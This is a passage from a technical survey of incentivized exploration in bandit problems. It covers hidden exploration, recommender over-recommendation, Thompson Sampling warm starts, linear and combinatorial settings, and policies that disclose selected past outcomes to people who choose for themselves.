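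N0 + (1/ε) · E[ R_bandit(N) ],

where R_bandit(N) is the regret of the chosen bandit algorithm, running by itself for N rounds.

The first term covers the initial samples, each of which adds at most 1 to the regret. The second is the regret that the bandit algorithm incurs in its own rounds, multiplied by 1/ε. The factor appears because each step of the algorithm takes 1/ε rounds on average, most of them spent on exploitation. An exploitation round adds no more regret on average than an exploration round would have at the same point, because it uses the best action given the same data. The bound can therefore treat every round as an exploration round.

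The factor of 1/ε matters less when the bandit algorithm's regret grows as a square root, because the algorithm runs for only about εT rounds. If R_bandit(N) is about √N, the second term is about (1/ε)√(εT), or √(T/ε), so a tenfold fall in ε raises this term only about threefold. When regret is logarithmic, almost the full factor remains.

In the noisy example, take 100 initial samples, a million people and a bandit algorithm whose regret is √(2N). The regret bound is about 2,700 with ε at 0.3, and about 8,900 with ε at 0.026, as the simple condition requires. An algorithm in full control would have a regret of about 1,400. Other algorithms avoid the factor 1/ε for some priors, as the next section explains.

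### When persuasion is impossible

Hidden exploration can begin only if V is positive for some number of initial samples. Put differently, some possible record of action 1 must make action 2 look better:

P( E[ μ(2) − μ(1) | n results from action 1 ] > 0 ) > 0 for some finite n.

This condition is sufficient, because an ε that satisfies the inequality then exists. Slivkins and Mansour and colleagues prove that it is also necessary if people take action 2 only when they strictly prefer it. Until somebody tries action 2, the algorithm has results only from action 1. If no such results could favour action 2, no message based on them can either, because a person's estimate after a message is an average over the records that could have produced it. Nobody therefore has a reason to be the first to try action 2, so nobody ever does.

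With independent priors, the condition reduces to a positive chance that μ(1) is below m2, much like the requirement for fixed rewards. If the actions are correlated, it can be impossible to persuade anyone to try action 2, even when action 1 might turn out to be bad. Suppose μ(1) is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, and μ(2) is higher by 0.1 with probability 0.4 and lower by 0.1 with probability 0.6, whatever μ(1) is. Action 2 is then worse by 0.02 on average. A thousand results from action 1 would show how good it is but leave the expected gap at 0.02. So nobody ever tries action 2, and the average loss stays at 0.04 per round.

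Even a prior that satisfies the condition can make exploration very slow. Suppose everyone starts from the uniform prior but knows that action 1 has succeeded in seven of eight earlier trials, so its expected success rate is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for action 2. Action 1 must now fail seven times in a row before action 2 looks better, which has a probability of about 0.0007. With only seven initial samples, the inequality in step 5 permits exploration about once in 15,000 rounds. With very many initial samples, it permits exploration about once in 258 rounds, because the algorithm can then recognise almost every case in which action 1's true success rate is below 0.5. A larger N0 therefore allows a larger ε but requires a longer wait before exploration begins.

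### More actions, and people with different circumstances

Mansour and colleagues' original reduction works with any fixed number of actions and uses phases of L people instead of independent draws. In each phase, the algorithm picks one person at random to explore and recommends to everyone else the action that looks best on the data from earlier phases. With two actions, the initial phases that collect samples of action 2 must each have at least 1 + (m1 − m2)/V people. In the noisy example with many samples, this bound is 2.25, so three people per phase are enough. The inverse of 2.25 is 0.44, which matches the limit calculated above for exploration that always tests action 2.

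With more actions, each person has more alternatives to the advice, so the algorithm first collects k samples of each action, going from the highest prior mean to the lowest. It hides the tests of action 3 among recommendations for whichever action looks best given the data from actions 1 and 2, which may be action 3 itself if the others have done badly. Once it has samples of every action, it starts the bandit algorithm.

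This works only if each action has a positive chance of looking better than all the others, by some fixed margin, once the algorithm has enough samples of the actions ranked above it. Mansour and colleagues show that this holds when the priors are independent, the prior means all differ, rewards are bounded, and every action's average reward could lie anywhere in the same interval. The phase length grows as the margin and the chance shrink, and in some examples it is exponential in the number of actions.

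The exploration slot can run algorithms designed for goals other than high reward. For example, a health authority might want to identify the worst treatments so it can ban them. Patients would normally avoid those treatments, but the reduction can get them tested at the same rate and slows the learning by only a constant factor.

The reduction also handles people who differ in context, meaning information that both they and the algorithm can observe, such as age and medical history. Context complicates the sampling stage because a treatment that older patients would choose unprompted may be the one that younger patients most want to avoid. Mansour and colleagues therefore sample ranks instead of actions. The algorithm first collects results from each patient's most promising treatment according to the prior for their context, then from the second most promising, and so on. If the order is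 A, B, C for older patients and C, A, B for younger ones, the second stage tests B on the older patients and A on the younger.

After that, the algorithm passes the context of each exploring patient to a bandit algorithm that uses contexts. The benchmark also changes, from the best single action to the best rule in a given list, where a rule assigns an action to every context. The list has to be limited, because even three treatments and twenty types of patient allow about 3.5 billion rules. The reduction preserves the growth rate of regret against such a list, again up to a factor that depends on the prior. It works with any list and any suitable bandit algorithm, which may use other feedback, such as the text of a review. The reduction covers only differences between patients that the algorithm can observe, and patients' private information is a separate problem.

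### When the algorithm knows little about the prior

Step 3 of hidden exploration requires exact Bayesian calculations from a prior that nobody is likely to know exactly. Mansour and colleagues therefore designed a second algorithm that requires only three facts about the prior: the order of the prior means, the smallest prior mean to within a factor of two, and an upper limit on N, a number that determines how much data is enough. The actions' priors must be independent, and each must allow any average reward between 0 and 1.

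The algorithm replaces posterior means with plain averages and adds a safety margin. With two actions, it first collects samples of action 1 and treats action 2 as the better choice only if action 1's average falls clearly below action 2's prior mean. As before, it hides tests of action 2 among honest recommendations. Once it has enough samples of both actions, it alternates between recommending them until the data clearly favour one, like the simple bandit algorithm described earlier.

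People have a reason to follow this alternation even though the algorithm doesn't try to give each of them the best action. If the recommended action were much worse than the other, the algorithm would almost certainly have dropped it before the alternation began, so following the advice risks only a small loss. There is also a fixed chance that the recommended action is much better and that the algorithm has already dropped the other one. With enough initial samples, the possible gain outweighs the possible loss.

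This algorithm has two advantages over the reduction. Its regret grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every set of average rewards, not just on average over a prior that may be wrong. It also works when people hold different priors, provided they agree on the order of the actions and each knows their own prior meets the conditions.

However, the guarantee holds only in the very long run. The proof requires a number of initial samples that grows with log T and with the square of a constant that depends on the prior. With two actions, uniform priors and a million people, that comes to about 645,000 samples of each action, or 1.29 million in total, more than there are people. As with ε, far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish that.

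### Over-recommending a new product

*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) applies the same idea to a market with a continuous stream of consumers. The model has one new product, such as a film. With probability p0 it is good and worth 1 to everyone; otherwise it is worth nothing. Watching it costs c, which is more than p0, so nobody would watch it without advice. If the film is good, proof eventually arrives, and it arrives sooner when more people are watching. If it is bad, no news comes, and the algorithm's estimate p of the chance that it is good slowly falls.

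Once proof arrives, the algorithm recommends the film to everyone. Before that, it recommends the film to a randomly chosen fraction of consumers without any evidence in its favour, which Che and Hörner call spam. Consumers cannot tell spam from a genuine endorsement, and they comply as long as the fraction is at most

(1 − c)(p0 − p) / ((1 − p0)(c − p)).

At the release, p equals p0 and the fraction is zero, because no proof can have arrived and any recommendation would be spam. As time passes, consumers think it more likely that proof has arrived, so the algorithm can send more spam. It stops sending spam when p falls to the level at which an algorithm in full control would also stop exploring.

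One of Che and Hörner's examples has p0 = 1/2 and c = 2/3. The permitted fraction starts at zero and climbs to about 31% by the time the algorithm gives up, at p ≈ 0.35. An algorithm in full control would show the film to everyone from the start and give up at the same p. Solving the model's equations for this example shows that the persuading algorithm takes about three times as long to reach that p. Incentives slow the learning but don't change the value of p at which it stops. This is a cleaner result than the bandit bounds provide, but it assumes that a single piece of good news proves the film is good.

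The algorithm also needs a source of information other than the consumers it persuades. In the bandit model, that source is the early results from action 1. Here, the alternative is to stay at home, which reveals nothing about the film, so the condition on the prior fails. Che and Hörner therefore assume some background learning, through the platform's own research or through fans who would watch the film regardless. Without it, spam is never credible and nobody explores. They cite the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs. In the model, such research finds good products directly and also makes it possible to persuade more users to test products.

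The policy also works only if recommendations are private. If consumers could see that the algorithm had recommended the film to only 20% of them, they would know that no proof had arrived and would all ignore the recommendation. With public recommendations, the algorithm can still induce exploration, but it must start a single campaign, aimed at everyone, at a random time.

### When early rewards count for more

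Regret gives rewards in round 1 and round 1,000,000 equal weight, which makes the losses from a slow start look small. *Crowdsourcing Exploration* (Papanastasiou, Bimpikis and Savva, 2018) instead multiplies each reward by a discount factor δ below 1 for every round that has passed. In its model, people choose between two service providers whose success probabilities are unknown. The benchmark is again an algorithm in full control, which would choose the provider with the higher Gittins index. This index is the highest discounted average reward obtainable by using a provider and choosing when to stop. It is never lower than the provider's current expected reward, because it includes the value of what further trials might reveal.

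Papanastasiou and colleagues first suppose that one provider's quality is known. In their example, the known provider succeeds 27% of the time, the new one has a uniform prior, and δ is 0.9. With full disclosure, people try the new provider twice and, if it fails both times, abandon it because its expected success rate has fallen to 25%. An algorithm in full control would give it at least one more chance. The algorithm can get that third trial simply by recommending the new provider in round 3 regardless of earlier results. The third person then learns nothing from the advice, expects a success rate of 50% and follows it.

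Recommendations provably achieve everything full control could, as long as the new provider has the higher expected reward at the start. The algorithm persists with the new provider longer than people would, so any recommendation to switch to the known provider is in the person's interest. Because the algorithm switches when the new provider looks bad, the new provider looks better, on average, in the cases where the algorithm still recommends it.

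The exception is a new provider that looks slightly worse but is worth testing. If the known provider in the example succeeded 60% of the time, using it forever would be worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Trying the new one once, and staying with it only after a success, would be worth 6.2. But nobody will try it, and the algorithm can't persuade them, because using a provider of known quality produces no information to persuade them with.

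When both qualities are unknown, recommendations typically do not give full control. The best policy solves a large linear program, which maximises a sum subject to linear constraints, including one for each person's willingness to comply. Over a finite number of rounds, this policy needs to randomise in at most one situation per round. It therefore hides information almost entirely by giving the same advice after different records, as the threshold policies do, rather than through the random draws used in hidden exploration.

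Bimpikis and Papanastasiou consider the program too large to solve in practice and test a simpler rule. For the first 50 rounds, the rule chooses the recommendations with the highest average Gittins index among those people would follow, then shows people everything. In twelve numerical examples with δ at 0.99, they measured the share of the possible benefit from learning that each policy captured, where 0% means telling people nothing and 100% means full control. Full disclosure captured between 6% and 88%, and the simple rule between 84% and 100%. The gap was widest, at 6% versus 84%, when people were fairly sure about the provider they preferred and knew little about the other.

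## How much regret incentives add

Hidden exploration multiplies the regret bound by a factor that depends on the prior and does not shrink as more people arrive. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) studies this loss, which it calls the price of incentives. It shows that when the actions' priors are independent, a well-known bandit algorithm incurs this loss only at the start.

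### Thompson Sampling

The algorithm is Thompson Sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. In each round, it does the following:

1. It computes the posterior from all the results so far.
2. It draws one possible set of average rewards at random from that posterior.
3. It picks the action that would be best if the draw were true.

Thompson sampling picks each action with the posterior probability that it is the best. Suppose both actions have uniform priors, action 1 has succeeded in seven of ten trials, and nobody has tried action 2. The posterior probability that action 2 is better is one in three, so the algorithm picks it one time in three. It explores less as the evidence becomes clearer. For any prior, its Bayesian regret is at most about √(KT), the best possible worst-case rate.

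Nothing in this rule takes account of incentives. In the first round, the recommendation is a random draw that tells people nothing, so they ignore it and take the action with the highest prior mean. Sellke and Slivkins prove that people will follow every recommendation once the algorithm has a warm start of

N = C · log(1/p) / g²

samples of each action. Here p is the smallest prior probability that any given action is the best, and C is a constant that is the same for every problem. The quantity g is the smallest value of E[μ(a) − μ(b); μ(a) > μ(b)] over all pairs of different actions, in either order.

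### Why a warm start is enough

With two actions, let G again be the posterior mean reward of action 2 minus that of action 1, and let Q be the posterior probability that action 2 is better. The algorithm recommends action 2 with probability Q, so people follow that recommendation if E[G·Q] is at least zero.

Without data, G is m2 − m1, which is negative if action 1 has the higher prior mean. With unlimited data, Q is 1 when action 2 is better and 0 otherwise, so E[G·Q] equals E[μ(2) − μ(1); μ(2) > μ(1)], which is positive. With N samples of each action, the posterior means are off by about 1/√N, and the formula for N makes N large enough that this error cannot cancel the gain. With more than two actions, the proof also uses the independence of the priors, which ensures that learning that an action is the best of all K cannot reduce its expected advantage over any other action.

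More data never makes people less willing to comply. A success of action 2 raises both G and Q, and a failure lowers both. Each stays the same on average, but their product rises on average because they move together. If the prior means are equal, E[G·Q] starts at zero and can only rise, so Thompson Sampling needs no warm start. Sellke and Slivkins prove this for any number of actions with independent priors.

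In the noisy example, suppose action 2's prior is a uniform distribution updated with one success and two failures, which gives the required mean of 0.4. Before any data, E[G·Q] is −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04. It is zero after one sample of each action and positive after two, so a warm start of two samples of each action is enough even if people break ties in favour of action 1. With g = 0.1 and p = 0.4, the theorem's formula gives 92 times the unspecified constant C. This bound is loose, like the simple condition on ε.

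### An added cost instead of a multiplied one

Let T₀ be the number of rounds it takes to collect the warm start. Each of these rounds adds at most 1 to the regret, so the total Bayesian regret is at most

T₀ + (a constant) · √(KT).

T₀ depends on the prior and the number of actions but not on T. If T₀ is 1,000, incentives add at most 1,000 to the regret, whether a million or a billion people follow. Sellke and Slivkins leave open whether incentives actually add much less than T₀, which is possible because many of the early rounds may add little regret.

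The algorithm must fix T₀ in advance. Suppose it switched to Thompson Sampling as soon as it had enough samples, and the collecting stage usually ran for a long time when action 2 was good. Suppose also that this stage never recommended action 2 during some known stretch of rounds. Anyone told to take action 2 in that stretch would realise that the switch had already happened, conclude that action 2 was probably bad, and perhaps refuse.

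A platform could buy the warm-start samples instead of persuading people to provide them, and then only the number of samples matters. Sellke and Slivkins show that if the priors come from a fixed, finite list and each action has some chance of being worse than any other action's prior mean, the number of samples needed per action grows at most in proportion to K, the number of actions. For Beta priors of limited strength, it grows only as log K. (Updating a uniform prior on successes and failures gives a Beta distribution.) A restaurant guide could therefore charge each new restaurant an entry fee to cover its first visits, and with these Beta priors the fee would rise very slowly with the number of restaurants.

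*Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) extends the warm-start theorem to correlated priors. Every action must have a positive chance of being the best and, when it is the best, a positive expected lead over each other action. The guarantee depends only on the warm-start data, so it holds even if some people ignored their recommendations after the warm start. The algorithm may also show people a ranking of all the actions. With independent uniform priors, about K³ log K samples of each action are then enough for people to choose the top-ranked action.

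Other standard algorithms besides Thompson Sampling also work after a warm start. Kalvit and colleagues prove similar results for UCB, which picks the action with the highest plausible average reward, and for a rule that picks the action with the highest observed average. They still consider Thompson Sampling the better choice for this problem.

### Collecting the first samples

If nobody pays for the warm start, the algorithm has to persuade people to provide it. Sellke and Slivkins designed ExponentialExploration to do this. It goes through the actions from highest prior mean to lowest, working in phases of N rounds and giving everyone in a phase the same recommendation.

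To begin testing action j, it relies on a rare event in which the first few samples of every earlier action all fail. Action j then looks best, so people have a good reason to take it. The algorithm uses this reason as cover for a test of action j that happens with a small probability p, whatever the rewards are. After that, each phase works as follows:

1. If the test has already happened, the algorithm has N samples of action j. It recommends action j when the data are favourable enough, so that the expected gain over each earlier action, averaged over all cases, is at least λ.
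2. If the test has not happened, the algorithm carries it out with a probability that makes the overall chance of a new test λp. Otherwise, it recommends the action that looks best.

Step 1 applies with probability p, so it adds at least λp to what people expect to gain by following a recommendation of action j. New tests happen with probability λp and no choice can lose more than 1, so they reduce this gain by at most λp. People therefore follow the recommendation, and the probability that the test has happened grows from p to (1 + λ)p. This makes favourable cases more likely, so more tests can be hidden among them in the next phase. The process ends when p reaches 1, at which point the samples are certain to have been collected.

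The algorithm sets λ to a tenth of the smallest expected advantage that any action has over a mixture of the earlier ones. In the noisy example above, that advantage is 0.1, so λ is 0.01. Starting at one in a million, the probability takes about 1,390 phases to reach 1. An algorithm that tested action j with a fixed probability of one in a million per phase would need a million phases on average, and no number of phases would guarantee a test.

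If z is the probability of the rare event in which all the earlier actions fail, the total time is at most about

(K · N / λ) · log(1/(λz)).

The logarithm is the main improvement on the method of Mansour and colleagues, in which the time can grow in proportion to 1/z. Suppose there are 20 actions and each of the first 19 has a 50% chance of failing its first trial. Then 1/z is about 524,000, but its natural logarithm is about 13.

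Sellke and Slivkins prove that suitable recommendations for step 1 exist. They give an efficient method for computing them for Beta priors, but no practical method that works for every prior.

### A limit on every algorithm

Some priors make exploration slow for any algorithm. Suppose an algorithm is certain to have tried action j at least once by round T, and let n be the number of people who have taken it by then. Each of them must have expected it to be at least as good as any alternative b. Adding these conditions over all the rounds gives

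E[ n · (μ(j) − μ(b)) ] ≥ 0.

The most favourable case has n = T when action j is better than b and n = 1 when it is worse. Even then, the condition requires

T ≥ E[ μ(b) − μ(j); μ(b) > μ(j) ] / E[ μ(j) − μ(b); μ(j) > μ(b) ].

The numerator is what the testers could lose when action j is worse, and the denominator is what each person could gain when it is better. The alternative b can also be a random choice among several actions. T must also be at least K, and at least the number of consecutive failures of the earlier actions needed before action j looks best.

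Sellke and Slivkins show that these lower limits match the running time of their algorithm, which is the upper bound, up to a power, as long as no prior has a very small variance. If the lower limit grows exponentially or polynomially in some quantity, so does the upper bound. The two can still be far apart, because one term of the upper bound contains the cube of the ratio above. For example, the lower limit can be 4,000 people when the upper bound is many billions.

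### Strong beliefs

The main obstacle is how sure people are of their beliefs. This is easy to measure with a Beta prior, which can be equivalent to a uniform prior plus M past trials. The table shows the lower bounds for two actions when everyone already knows the results of the past trials.

| Past trials of action 1 | Past trials of action 2 | People needed to be certain of a new trial of action 2 |
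|---|---|---|
| 6 successes in 10 | 4 successes in 10 | at least 9 |
| 60 successes in 100 | 40 successes in 100 | at least about 3,900 |
| 120 successes in 200 | 80 successes in 200 | at least about 550,000 |
| 60 successes in 100 | none | at least 21 |

In the first three rows, the expected rewards differ by about 0.2, but the number of people rises steeply because action 2 becomes less likely to be the better one. An algorithm in full control would need only one person in each row. Sellke and Slivkins prove that the number of people is exponential in M whenever two actions have priors of strength M or more and their means differ by a fixed amount. They also find that the number is exponential in one over the variance for bell-shaped (truncated Gaussian) priors.

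The last row is much easier, although people are just as sure about action 1 as in the second row. It represents the common case where one option is familiar and the other is new. Action 1 must still fail 21 times in a row before action 2 looks better. This is very unlikely, but the probability affects the running time only through its logarithm. Action 2 also has a good chance of being much better than action 1, so the algorithm can easily hide its tests among recommendations based on evidence that action 2 is better. For two actions with Beta priors whose means are not extreme, Sellke and Slivkins show that the time is polynomial in the strength of the stronger belief and exponential only in that of the weaker one. With more actions, the exponential dependence can disappear for one familiar action but not for two.

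### The number of actions

For a fixed, finite list of possible priors, the time needed grows either slowly or very fast with the number of actions, K. Let m be the highest prior mean on the list. If every prior on the list allows an average reward above m, the time grows at most in proportion to K³, or to K with a refined algorithm. This condition holds for any list of priors that have positive density everywhere between 0 and 1.

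If an action's prior allows only average rewards below m, certain combinations of actions take time exponential in K. Suppose 50 restaurants each have a prior mean of 0.6, and a 51st can have an average of 0.5 at most. Someone who distrusts a recommendation of the 51st can pick one of the others at random. That choice averages less than 0.5 only if the 50 restaurants are unusually bad as a group, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially as their number grows. If the 51st restaurant could have an average above 0.6, its own good results could justify recommending it, and the algorithm would not have to wait for all the others to do badly.

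The condition for getting people to try the worse-looking of two actions extends to any number of actions. Sellke and Slivkins prove that, with independent priors and success-or-failure rewards, an algorithm can get people to try action i exactly when

P( μ(j) < E[μ(i)] ) > 0 for every other action j.

The proof excludes unusual priors that allow only two average rewards, one of which is 1. Comparing the actions in pairs is enough because they are independent, so all the rivals could turn out badly at the same time. The algorithm can drop any action that fails this test, since hearing about another action would never make people switch to it. Regret still grows in proportion to T if a dropped action might have been the best.

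### Choosing combinations

Many choices consist of parts, such as a route made up of road segments or an outfit made up of clothes. There are 184,756 ways to pick 10 items out of 20, so even added regret proportional to K, the number of choices, would be too high. In *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration*, Hu, Ngo and colleagues (2022) study choices among subsets of d items, where the algorithm sees the reward of every item in the chosen subset. The items' priors are independent, but subsets that share items have correlated rewards.

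Thompson Sampling works here too, after a number of samples per item that is polynomial in d, the number of items. The Bayesian regret is at most T₀ plus about √(dT log d), so it doesn't depend on the number of sets. Hu and colleagues found that collecting the samples is much harder. Their method takes time exponential in d if all the sets have the same size and the items have Beta priors, and exponential in d² if the sets can have any size. A different method allows other priors but takes time exponential in d³.

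Sellke (2023), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*, adapts ExponentialExploration to this problem. The time to collect N samples of each item is then at most about

d^(3+α) · N^(1+α) / λ,

where α depends on how unlikely very low rewards are. Here λ measures how much an algorithm that knew all the average rewards could make people prefer sets containing a given item, for the item where this is hardest. The time is polynomial unless λ is itself exponentially small. Sellke also proves a lower bound based on a similar quantity, but the two bounds need not match. With separate actions, the algorithm can always explore in order of prior mean, whereas items that appear together in sets have no such natural order.

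### Rewards that depend on features

A travel site may offer thousands of hotels but describe each one by a few features, such as price and location. In the linear model, each action is a list of d numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with d unknown weights. A stay at one hotel then gives information about others, and the algorithm needs only enough trials to learn the weights.

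Sellke proves that Thompson Sampling is incentive-compatible after a polynomial number of samples, as long as the samples give information about every combination of the weights. The theorem assumes that no two actions are too similar and that the prior is uniform over a convex region that extends some distance in every direction from zero. The required number of samples also grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but Kalvit and colleagues remove this dependence when the sequence of warm-start actions is fixed in advance. After the warm start, regret is at most about d√(T log T).

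However, more data can make people less willing to comply in this model. Sellke gives an example with two features, whose weights are each zero on average, and three actions: action 1 is (1, 0), action 2 is (−1, 0) and action 3 is (1.8, 0.6). The first person expects zero from every action, so they have no reason to refuse. If they try action 1 or 2, the result gives information only about the first weight. When the second person hears "take action 1", they infer that the first weight is probably positive. Action 3 multiplies that weight by 1.8, so they prefer action 3.

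Collecting the samples can also take time exponential in d. In another of Sellke's examples, the only way to learn about the last feature is to choose an action that gives up the benefits of all the others. People would do this only if the other features looked almost worthless in total, which is exponentially unlikely. This holds even if people will accept a small expected loss.

Schiffer and Sellke (2025), in *Geometry Meets Incentives*, show that a polynomial number of samples is enough if the actions form a d-dimensional ball, so that people can choose any mix of features up to a fixed total size. The ball helps because even weak evidence changes what people choose. The best action in a ball points in the same direction as the expected weights, so it moves slightly when beliefs change slightly. In the exponential example, the actions form a shape with corners, and the best one under the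 prior is a corner, which remains the best choice after a little new information.

The algorithm uses these small movements to explore one new direction at a time:

1. It finds a message after which the directions it has already explored have an expected value of zero. People who receive this message are willing to try a new direction. The message may be exponentially rare.
2. It creates a signal that equals the tester's reward if the test happened and pure noise if it did not. The sign of this signal carries a tiny amount of information about the new direction, so the next recommendation can lean slightly that way.
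3. It averages the results of many people who follow the tilted recommendation and uses the sign of the average to choose the next one, which leans at least twice as far. It repeats this until it has explored the new direction properly.

The starting chance can be exponentially small because repeated doubling makes the sample count depend on it only logarithmically. With 20 dimensions and a starting tilt of 1/6²⁰, about 52 doublings bring the tilt to around 1. The prior must have some spread in every direction, must not make extreme weights too likely, and must leave some chance that any given direction is good. Schiffer and Sellke expect the result to extend to other smooth shapes. If Thompson Sampling follows this stage, people may have to accept a small expected loss, because the existing guarantee of full compliance requires clearly separate actions.

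### Choices with several steps

In reinforcement learning, each choice can affect which options come later, as a driver's first turn determines which roads are available next. Simchowitz and Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning*, study a sequence of people who each face a fresh copy of the same problem, with S possible situations, A actions and H steps. Each person commits to a complete plan at the start. The algorithm is designed to get people to try every reachable combination of situation, action and step.

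If the algorithm treated every plan as a separate action, existing methods could take time exponential in the number of plans, which is itself exponential in S and H. Simchowitz and Slivkins instead use hidden hallucination. In each phase, the algorithm shows almost everyone an honest record of selected earlier journeys. One randomly chosen person sees a record with the true movements but invented low rewards for everything that earlier people in the record tried. People know that the rewards may be invented, but if the phase is long enough, they think it more likely that the rewards really are low. The chosen person therefore picks a plan that leads to something new.

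With independent rewards, this takes a number of people exponential in S × A × H. The guarantee is weak even for tiny problems. With three situations, two actions, two steps and fixed rewards drawn from uniform priors, the theorem sets each phase at about 1.6 trillion people. If the algorithm then uses the data to give everyone honest advice, and every combination that can occur is reachable with some minimum probability, regret grows as T^(2/3). Simchowitz and Slivkins leave open whether a polynomial number of people could be enough and whether regret could grow as √T.

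### The main results

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. T₀ is the time needed to collect the warm start.

| Setting | Main assumptions | Regret or sample count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| K actions | independent priors, warm start | regret T₀ + √(KT) | Sellke and Slivkins |
| K actions with equal prior means | independent priors | regret √(KT), no warm start | Sellke and Slivkins |
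| Collecting the warm start for K actions | independent Beta priors of strength up to M | time proportional to K and exponential in M | Sellke and Slivkins |
| K actions with correlated priors | each action can be the best | fixed number of samples per action before Thompson Sampling | Kalvit and colleagues |
| Sets of d items | independent priors for items | regret T₀ + √(dT log d), with T₀ exponential in d or worse | Hu and colleagues |
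| Collecting N samples of each of d items | independent priors that are not too concentrated | time d^(3+α) · N^(1+α) / λ | Sellke |
| Linear rewards with d features | clearly separate actions, uniform prior over a convex region | polynomial warm start, which can take exponential time to collect | Sellke |
| Linear rewards, actions in a d-dimensional ball | prior with some spread in every direction | polynomial time to collect the samples | Schiffer and Sellke |
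| Reinforcement learning | independent rewards | time exponential in S × A × H, then regret T^(2/3) | Simchowitz and Slivkins |

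## Showing selected past outcomes instead of giving recommendations

The policies described so far send people only a recommendation. People follow it because they can work out what it implies, using a prior they share with the algorithm. Nicole Immorlica, Jieming Mao, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Steven Wu proposed an alternative in 2018 and revised it in March 2026. Their algorithm shows each person the actual choices and rewards of some earlier people, then lets that person decide without a recommendation.

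Slivkins presents this design as a way to relax the assumption that people are perfect Bayesian reasoners, who would never be reluctant to follow advice that comes without evidence. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, keep recommendations and drop the shared prior in another way, by assuming that people are unsure of their place in the queue.

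### Fixing the lists in advance

Before the first person arrives, the algorithm chooses which earlier people's actions and rewards each person t will see. Because it makes these choices before seeing any results, it cannot cherry-pick. If it could choose after reading 50 good and 50 bad reviews of a restaurant, for example, it could show only the good ones.

A second rule for the lists is that anyone who sees a person's result must also see everything that person saw. Without this rule, a person's choice could reflect information that later people can't see. Suppose person 2 takes action 2 because they saw action 1 fail for person 1. If person 3 saw only person 2's result, they would have to guess why person 2 chose action 2. The rule removes this guesswork by requiring that person 3 also see person 1's result. Immorlica and colleagues call a policy that obeys both rules an order-based disclosure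 policy.

Under these rules, people can take the data at face value. Let a(s) and r(s) be the action and reward of person s. For given average rewards μ, the probability of the record that person t sees is the product, over everyone in it, of

P( a(s) | what s saw ) · P( r(s) | μ(a(s)) ).

The first factor does not depend on μ, because person s chose using information that is also in the record. It therefore cancels when Bayes' rule compares one set of average rewards with another. Person t can treat the record as if somebody had fixed the actions beforehand and written down the rewards. This works for any prior, and person t doesn't need to know how the others chose. However, people still have to trust that the algorithm fixed the lists in advance, since somebody reading 500 reviews cannot check this.

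### How people respond to the data

Immorlica and colleagues do not assume that people apply Bayes' rule. In their model, rewards are 0 or 1, and each action's average reward lies between 1/3 and 2/3. People estimate each action's average reward and take the action with the highest estimate. The estimates satisfy two conditions:

- If a person sees N results for an action, and N is at least some fixed number N_est, their estimate is within 1/(16√N) of the observed average.
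- If a person sees no results for an action, their estimate is at least 1/3.

If a person has seen at least one result but fewer than N_est, their estimate can be anything. N_est is the amount of data needed to override people's initial beliefs, so it measures how strong those beliefs are.

The first condition allows only a small bias. People may be optimistic about Chinese restaurants and pessimistic about Italian ones, or choose partly at random, but with 100 results their estimate must be within about 0.006 of the observed average. Chance alone typically moves that average by 0.05.

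Bayesian reasoners can also satisfy the conditions, but may need a large N_est. With a uniform prior, the estimate after S successes in N trials is (S + 1)/(N + 2). In the worst case, this estimate is within the permitted range only when N is at least 252.

### Focus groups

If short-sighted people saw all past outcomes, they could settle permanently on the worse action. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies this case, with everyone given the same N₀ initial results for each action. If people choose the action with the higher observed average and the two actions' expected rewards differ by less than about 1/√N₀, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better one is at least a constant times 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the initial data therefore only halves this lower bound. The problem remains when people are moderately optimistic or pessimistic, but even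 a small share of sufficiently optimistic people can greatly reduce the loss.

Immorlica and colleagues' simplest policy has two levels. It divides the first people to arrive into many focus groups, and each member sees only the results of earlier members of their own group. Everyone who arrives later sees the complete record.

Suppose action 1 succeeds 50% of the time and action 2 succeeds 60% of the time. People estimate an untried action at 0.5, use the observed average otherwise, and settle ties in favour of action 1. With 1,000 focus groups of two people each, the policy works as follows:

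1. The first member of every group takes action 1.
2. In about 500 groups, action 1 succeeds. The second member sees an average of 1 and takes action 1 again.
3. In the other 500 or so, action 1 fails. The second member sees an average of 0 and tries action 2.
4. The 2,001st person sees about 1,500 results for action 1 and 500 for action 2.

Nobody in these groups intends to explore. The second member of each group takes the action that looks better to them, and in half of the groups, bad luck makes action 2 look better. A single group has far too little data to identify the better action, but the groups' combined data give an estimate of the 0.1 difference with a standard error of about 0.025. The 2,001st person therefore has less than one chance in 20,000 of picking the worse action.

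The general proof uses groups of L = (K − 1) · N_est + 1 people, where K is the number of actions. If every member of a group receives a reward of 0, the group must try every action. If it missed one, someone would have chosen an action that had already failed N_est times. No one would do so, because that action's estimate would be at most 1/16, while an untried action's estimate would be at least 1/3. Since each reward is 0 with probability at least 1/3, a group tries every action with probability at least (1/3)^L.

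This bound is extremely loose. For two actions and people with uniform priors, N_est is 252, so the groups have 253 members and the bound is about 10⁻¹²¹. But such people would switch after one initial failure, which happens with probability at least 1/3. The bound also falls exponentially with the number of actions. With ten actions, it is one in 59,049 even when N_est is 1.

The number of groups, G, involves a trade-off. More groups mean that more people choose with little information, while fewer groups leave everyone else with a less accurate record. Ignoring constants, the regret is about

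G + T · √(log T / G).

The two terms balance when G is about T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3), and the regret is then about the same size. Almost everyone sees the full record, and their average loss is about T^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million people, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Group aggregators

The two-level policy fixes the amount of testing in advance, so its regret cannot beat T^(2/3) in the worst case. To do better, a policy must test more when two actions are hard to tell apart. The algorithm fixes the lists in advance, so it cannot add focus groups when the results are close, but it can arrange the lists so that people explore more in those cases.

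When there are two actions, Immorlica and colleagues do this by adding a middle level. They sort the focus groups into clusters and assign a set of people called group aggregators to each cluster. An aggregator sees all the results from their own cluster but nothing from other clusters or other aggregators. Everyone after the aggregators sees the full record.

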